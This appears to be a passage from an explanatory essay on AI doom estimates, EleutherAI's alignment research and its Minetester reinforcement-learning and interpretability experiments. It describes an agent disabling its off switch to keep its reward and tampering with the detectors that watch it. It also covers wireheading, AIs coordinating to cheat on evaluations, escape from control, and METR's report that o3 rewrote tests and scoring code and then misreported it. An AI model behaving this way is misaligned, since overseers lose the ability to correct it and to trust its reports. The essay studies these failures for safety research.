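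Other people's figures have the same problem. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* says that people define doom differently and often don't say what period their figures cover. In one study on the list, experts gave 3% for an existential catastrophe and 12% for a lesser catastrophe, so the choice of outcome alone changed the answer fourfold. Political assumptions matter as much. According to the list, PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, gives a 60% chance of avoiding doom, most of which is the chance that people pause AI. If pausing accounted for 45 of those 60 points, his probability of doom without a pause would be 40 in 55, or 73%. A reader who saw only his overall figure of 40% would greatly underestimate how worried he is about the technology.

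A single number can still show that two people disagree, but explaining why requires separate probabilities, such as the chance that AI takes control by a given year if nobody slows it down. A published summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's Greenblatt interview puts his probability of some form of AI takeover by 2040 at roughly 35 to 40%. That estimate at least specifies an event and a date, although not everyone would call every takeover doom.

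Huebner and Trazzi spent about two minutes on the best counterarguments to his 90% figure, but the episode notes do not list them. A common one is that doom requires a long chain of events. For example, somebody must build a powerful enough AI, it must have harmful aims, and people must fail to notice or stop it. If doom needs five independent steps, each must be about 98% likely for the total to reach 90%, and few claims about the future deserve that much confidence. The usual reply is that survival may be the outcome that requires several things to go right, such as a technical solution, enough time to apply it, and rivals who apply it too. If there are three independent requirements, each 46% likely, the probability of survival is about 10%, so a 90% probability of doom does not require extreme confidence about any of them. The disagreement is about whether disaster or survival is the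 default outcome, and multiplying probabilities cannot settle that.

Trazzi also asked how Huebner approached life with such a high probability of doom and so little time. He had rejected despair in his 2022 comment, and a year later he was still working on alignment. Nobody appears to have published a response to the interview.

### Dalrymple's fall to under 5%

Dalrymple's estimate was once closer to Huebner's. An introduction to his July 2026 episode, written by the AI model Fable 5, put his 2022 figure "in the seventies". In the interview, he gave his current figure as less than 5%. In Yudkowsky's log odds, going from 70% to 5% is a shift of about five and a half bits, while reaching 5% from Huebner's 90% would take more than seven.

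As a child, Dalrymple believed that very intelligent machines would also be wise. He abandoned that belief after AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that learned without any human games, beat an earlier version that had studied them. He reasoned that if a machine could master strategy without learning anything from people, it might also become dangerous without acquiring human values. He then spent years on ways to contain untrustworthy AI.

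From GPT-2 onwards he questioned each new language model to see whether it was becoming wise. He thought none of them were until 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 began to impress him. In *Dialogue*, a written exchange with Gabriel Alfour from January 2026, he still accepted that an AI could be strategically brilliant and morally bad. But he now thought that, in practice, the most efficient way to build a capable AI involves having it learn almost all human concepts, which makes good behaviour much easier to get.

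Dalrymple also relies on an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code and it began praising Hitler when asked about politicians. He infers that models represent good and evil along a single direction, so training in one virtue should strengthen others. Rewarding a model only for passing tests encourages it to cheat, as he thinks happened with OpenAI's o3, but he argues that companies have a commercial reason to fix this because customers dislike dishonest products.

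His remaining 5% consists of five risks of about 1% each:

- He is wrong that AI tends towards wisdom.
- Solar farms outcompete agriculture for land, and people starve.
- Somebody uses AI to make an exceptionally deadly pathogen.
- A country launches a first strike with military AI.
- Two powerful and violent coalitions go to war.

The first estimate looks too low. Dalrymple has changed his mind twice about whether intelligence brings goodness, and his main evidence is his own conversations with the models. He concedes that he "can't even transfer the evidence" to anyone else. If he is wrong, disaster would not be guaranteed, but putting the total risk from this source at 1% requires either great confidence in his judgement or strong protection if it fails.

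The host, Nathan Labenz, worried that an AI trusted with months of work might turn against its user once in a thousand tasks. Dalrymple proposed having twenty AIs work together. He said this would be safe even if each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of defecting every day, because a majority would never defect at once. If the failures are independent, he is right, since the daily chance that at least eleven of the twenty defect is about 2 in 10²⁸. But if all twenty share a flaw and fail together, the chance is still one in a thousand each day, or 31% over a year. When Labenz raised this possibility, Dalrymple replied that giving the AIs different instructions would probably be enough, and that using different underlying models would help further. However, the summary of Greenblatt's interview mentions AIs that already coordinate with each other to cheat on evaluations.

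Dalrymple thinks that the race is past the point of no return and that some AIs will escape human control. He is still optimistic, mainly because he expects many well-behaved AIs to contain the others, not because he expects a slower race. The 2026 evidence about takeoff speed therefore bears only indirectly on his disagreement with someone like Huebner. A faster takeoff would leave less time to correct mistakes, but Dalrymple thinks there will be fewer serious mistakes to correct.

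The definition of doom also matters. Dalrymple considers it "100% inevitable" that biological humans will gradually lose power, and expects them to have none, even collectively, in a hundred years. He thinks this could be good for them and does not count it as doom. If Huebner's "toast" includes any permanent loss of human control, Dalrymple gives that outcome a higher probability than Huebner does.

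## The alignment research Huebner was leading

Huebner gave humanity a one-in-ten chance, but he didn't commit EleutherAI's alignment work to any single way of improving it. In the plan that EleutherAI published two months before the interview, he called the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers do not yet agree on the central problems or how to solve them. When somebody proposes a strategy, somebody else finds a counterexample, and although the strategy can sometimes be repaired, the flaw is often fundamental. Huebner thought this made it hard to commit to one line of research, and harder still to commit to a grand strategy for the whole problem. He wanted a way to choose projects and the freedom to change course.

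A project had to pass three tests:

- The people working on it are enthusiastic about it.
- EleutherAI believes it will not increase existential risk from AI on balance.
- EleutherAI is better equipped for it than anyone else, or others are neglecting it although it seems interesting or important.

The first test suited a group that relied on volunteers, but the second is much harder to apply. Huebner promised to check even projects presented as helping alignment, but the plan included no method for weighing a safety benefit against a gain in capabilities. Software for studying agents, for example, also helps people train better agents.

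Of the research directions the plan then listed, interpretability, which means working out what a neural network computes by examining its internals, had taken most of the group's recent effort. EleutherAI's interpretability project *Interpreting Across Time* studies how a model's behaviour develops during training and how its trainers could encourage or suppress parts of that behaviour. Huebner was also interested in extracting the knowledge stored in models and in testing proposed alignment schemes in practice, even ones that would eventually fail. Two other directions were theoretical: why AI systems work when their assumptions about the world are wrong, and how to verify what a computer has done. The remaining direction, specifying values for embedded agents, led to his main experimental project.

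### Embedded agency and Alignment-MineTest

In the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning (RL), an agent acts, and its environment returns an observation and a reward. The agent cannot change the rule that computes the reward. A real AI system, however, runs on a computer in the same world as its task, its reward and its overseers, a situation known as embedded agency. Huebner worried that any mechanism for aligning or correcting such a system is also part of its environment, so the system can interfere with it. The classic case is wireheading, in which an agent seizes control of its reward signal instead of doing the intended task. He suspected that more sophisticated ways of specifying values would have similar problems.

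Corrigibility, an agent's readiness to let its operators correct it or shut it down, runs into the same difficulty. Suppose an agent will get a reward of 10 for finishing a task, but there is a 50% chance that its operator will stop it first. Disabling the off switch prevents this but reduces its reward by 1. The agent's average reward is 5 if it leaves the switch alone and 9 if it disables the switch, so it would prefer to disable the switch even if it had no fear of death. Its designers could penalise it for touching the switch, but an embedded agent might then tamper with whatever detects the touch.

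According to EleutherAI's second retrospective, its alignment work revived in the second half of 2022, and some members were particularly concerned with embedded agency. That work included Alignment-MineTest, with AI_WAIFU as its main contact. In *For more people to learn about the EleutherAI/minetest project*, the GitHub user Pantyhose-X (2023) reproduced the project's original outline. According to the outline, alignment research was mostly theoretical, and the leading approaches assumed a hard boundary between the AI and its environment. A game could not remove that boundary completely but would come much closer to doing so. In the outline's account, interpretability researchers also mostly studied image classifiers and text generators, which receive all the relevant information directly, whereas an agent in a game has to keep track of things it can't currently see.

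The team chose Minetest (since renamed Luanti), an open-source engine for games in which players dig and build with blocks, as in Minecraft. Researchers already trained agents in Minecraft, but their usual software, MineRL, relied on an ageing Microsoft framework. Minecraft was also closed-source, so people who wanted to change the game had to decompile it first. Minetest lets anyone change the rules with short programs called mods, so a researcher can add an off switch or a reward machine to the game world.

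EleutherAI's software, Minetester, turns this engine into a training environment. In Minetest, a server maintains the world and a client shows it to the player. Minetester extends the modding interface so that a mod can set a reward for an event, such as a player digging up part of a tree, and send that reward to the client. A Python wrapper connects the client to the learning program. Minetester also synchronizes the client and server so that the game stays deterministic and an action has consistent effects. Minetester can run without a display.

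### The wood-breaking experiment

On 8 July 2023, eight days before the interview came out, Huebner and four colleagues published a post on EleutherAI's blog describing Minetester and a first experiment. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of the simplest RL algorithms, to try to train an agent to break wood. PPO lets an agent act, makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and limits how much the agent's behaviour can change in one update.

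Standard PPO did not work at all. The agent acted at random, and the blocks it did break were almost never wood, so it had almost no rewards to learn from. Other teams had solved this problem by using recordings of human players or simpler controls. Huebner's team would have preferred an agent that explored and built skills by itself, but knew of nobody who had made that work.

Instead, they made the task easier by restricting the agent to a few camera movements and to moving left, right and forward, locking some actions such as digging, and adding a reward for jumping. They also used reward shaping, with a mod that could reward the agent for having a tree in view or standing near one, as well as for breaking wood.

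Reward shaping can produce the misbehaviour that the project hoped to study. Suppose breaking a log earns a reward of 1, keeping a tree in view earns 0.01 per step, and the agent values a reward 1% less for each step it is delayed. Staring at a tree forever is then worth 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1, the same as breaking a log immediately. The team reported no such behaviour. Their agent learned to break wood, and sometimes left the bottom log of a tree in place so it could climb up and reach more logs.

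They then tried to work out how the trained network did this. The network received several recent low-resolution, greyscale frames from the game. Three layers of filters processed these frames and passed the result to two outputs, one that chose actions and one that estimated future reward.

The team first examined the network without showing it the game, by adjusting artificial images step by step to strengthen a chosen output. The images that the network rated most valuable contained a repeating pattern but nothing recognisable. The parts of the screen that mattered differed between images that made it turn left and images that made it turn right. The team called this "very flimsy evidence", but it suggested that the agent might keep moving forward and turn towards whichever side of the picture looked rougher, since trees look rough.

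Screenshots from the game provided a better test. The team measured how strongly the network favoured turning one way over the other. Mirroring a picture reversed the result, and this held for several kinds of tree and background. Mirroring doesn't change a picture's overall brightness, so the network must have been responding to where things were. It also steered correctly both by day, when trees are darker than their surroundings, and at night, when they are brighter, so it couldn't have been simply steering towards the darker or brighter side.

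The network's first layer detected edges, light and darkness. In the second layer, most of the neurons the team could interpret responded to brightness, but there was a large group they couldn't interpret. One neuron detected trees fairly consistently, and the team found another tree detector in the third layer. They calculated that a small change in the third-layer detector's activity would strongly affect steering in the expected direction. This is good evidence that the neuron contributed to steering, but the team didn't report switching it off to see whether the agent could still find trees.

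They could not fully explain the network, and further work on it brought diminishing returns. The network was clearly asymmetrical, although the game world is mostly symmetrical. They suspected random effects of training but could not rule out that the asymmetry helped. They also warned that their interpretation depended on knowing the game. Without that knowledge, the training objective and recordings of whole episodes, they thought it would be much harder to determine what the agent's behaviour would lead to. An overseer looking for a hidden aim might lack this information.

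The experiment showed that Minetester worked and that people could partly reverse-engineer a simple agent. It did not test wireheading or corrigibility. The agent had no operator to obey and no off switch to disable, and none of its few actions could change the code that set its reward.

For tests of that kind, the team planned to use model-based RL, in which an agent learns to predict the effects of its actions and uses the predictions to choose among them. They thought such agents might be easier to interpret because they represent more of their environment internally, though never all of it. The LessWrong essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* argues that an agent of this kind, if it plans ahead, is generally trying to do something other than maximise its reward signal. If so, the tests could have surprising results. An agent that wanted wood, for instance, might have no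 interest in wireheading, but it might resist operators who tried to change what it wanted, and so fail a test of corrigibility instead.

### What followed

Almost 56 minutes into the interview, Huebner and Trazzi discussed a project on Markov chains and language models. A Markov chain is a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. A language model with a fixed context window fits this definition if the state is the text in that window. The model generates a token, adds it to the end and drops the oldest one, which gives the next state. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 2,048, there are about 10⁹⁶²³ possible states when the window is full, too many to write out the chain. Trazzi's episode notes name the project without describing its method, and no paper seems to have come of it. Huebner's three posts on EleutherAI's blog,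 from 2023 and 2024, cover the alignment plan, Minetester and outside evaluation of training data.

The team does not appear to have published the planned experiments on model-based RL and corrigibility either. As of March 2025, the code for interpreting the wood-breaking agent, EleutherAI's *minetest-interpretabilty-notebook* (2023), had last changed the day before the blog post. In September 2026, EleutherAI's *Alignment* page still listed Alignment-MineTest as a current project but showed no paper or software release from it. EleutherAI's *Alignment MineTest* page describes the work as being in its "early stages" and gives demonstrations of corrigibility failures as a long-term hope.

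Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, has proposed training an AI with corrigibility as its only goal. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in October 2025, he said that essentially no empirical work had followed, neither benchmarks nor training runs. He was talking about his own proposal, but his remark suggests that others had still done little of the experimental work on corrigibility that Huebner had hoped to do.

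Another team built a separate RL environment on the same engine. Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano (2024) described it in *Craftium* and presented it in 2025 at ICML, a major machine learning conference. Like Minetester, the platform sets rewards through mods and synchronises the client with the server. *Craftium* compares it with eleven other frameworks but not with Minetester. The platform supports several agents in one world, a feature Huebner's team had planned to add to Minetester.

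In one of their examples, Malagón and colleagues also used PPO to train an agent to chop trees. By default, an agent can press any combination of 21 keys, which gives about two million possibilities, not counting mouse movements, so they kept only the actions the task needed. Their agent received a reward of 1 for each tree it chopped and learned to chop more than six per episode. The published reward code contains no bonus for seeing or approaching a tree. Restricting the actions may therefore have mattered more in Huebner's experiment than shaping the reward, although the two teams used different worlds and settings.

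Craftium also runs about 2,670 more steps per second than the Minecraft-based software MineDojo, which makes it 38 times as fast. Those figures imply that ten million steps of training would take about an hour in Craftium and more than a day and a half in MineDojo. The examples in the paper test survival, combat and exploration, but not whether an agent accepts correction. Somebody could now run the experiments Huebner planned in less time, but would still have to design them.

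Huebner's own next post, written with Irina Bejan in October 2024, was about a different problem: outside evaluators can usually only query a finished model, because developers don't want to expose private data or trade secrets. EleutherAI worked with OpenMined, which develops software for controlled access to data, to let an evaluator search a private training dataset. The evaluator wrote a search program and tested it on mock data with the same structure. EleutherAI, playing the developer, reviewed the program, ran it on the real data and returned a summary of the results.

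The evaluator searched more than 200,000 documents for three relatively harmless biological agents, which stood in for dangerous ones. The keyword search gave more weight to words that were rare across the collection. In the table, precision is the share of returned documents that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search found.

| Search term | Precision | Recall |
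|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| "RSV" | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| "influenza" | 0.21 | 0.57 |

The search worked for Bejan and Huebner's purpose, since they only wanted to know whether the data contained the agents. But it missed two-fifths of the relevant documents, which is a serious weakness in a check on what a model could learn. They thought a better search method could reduce this weakness. A harder problem, which they left for future work, is that the evaluator had to trust the developer to run the approved program on the promised data. This is a practical case of the verification problem Huebner listed in his 2023 plan.

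### Reward hacking after 2023

In the 2023 plan, Huebner wrote that EleutherAI had not seen wireheading-type problems in deployed systems, but worried that more capable systems might have them. Researchers had already seen experimental agents exploit badly designed rewards, a behaviour known as reward hacking. By 2025, it had appeared in released products. That June, METR reported that recent models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes cheated on programming and research tasks. Some changed the tests or the scoring code, and others found the answer the grader would use. o3 answered no when METR asked whether users would want this.

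Rewriting the scoring code is close to wireheading, because the agent interferes with the measure of success instead of doing the task. It could do this because it had access to the code, which was Huebner's point about embedded agents. But METR was testing finished models, and their scores did not feed back into training. The models may have been repeating behavior that had earned rewards during training, rather than pursuing high scores for their own sake. Cheating on a test also doesn't show that a model would resist being shut down.

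Huebner's statement about deployed systems was therefore out of date within about two years, and his worry was justified. But the problem appeared in language models, and his team had built Minetester to study agents outside language modelling. A language model that can edit files and run programs already works in the same environment as its tests, so researchers can now study some of the failures he had in mind without a block game.
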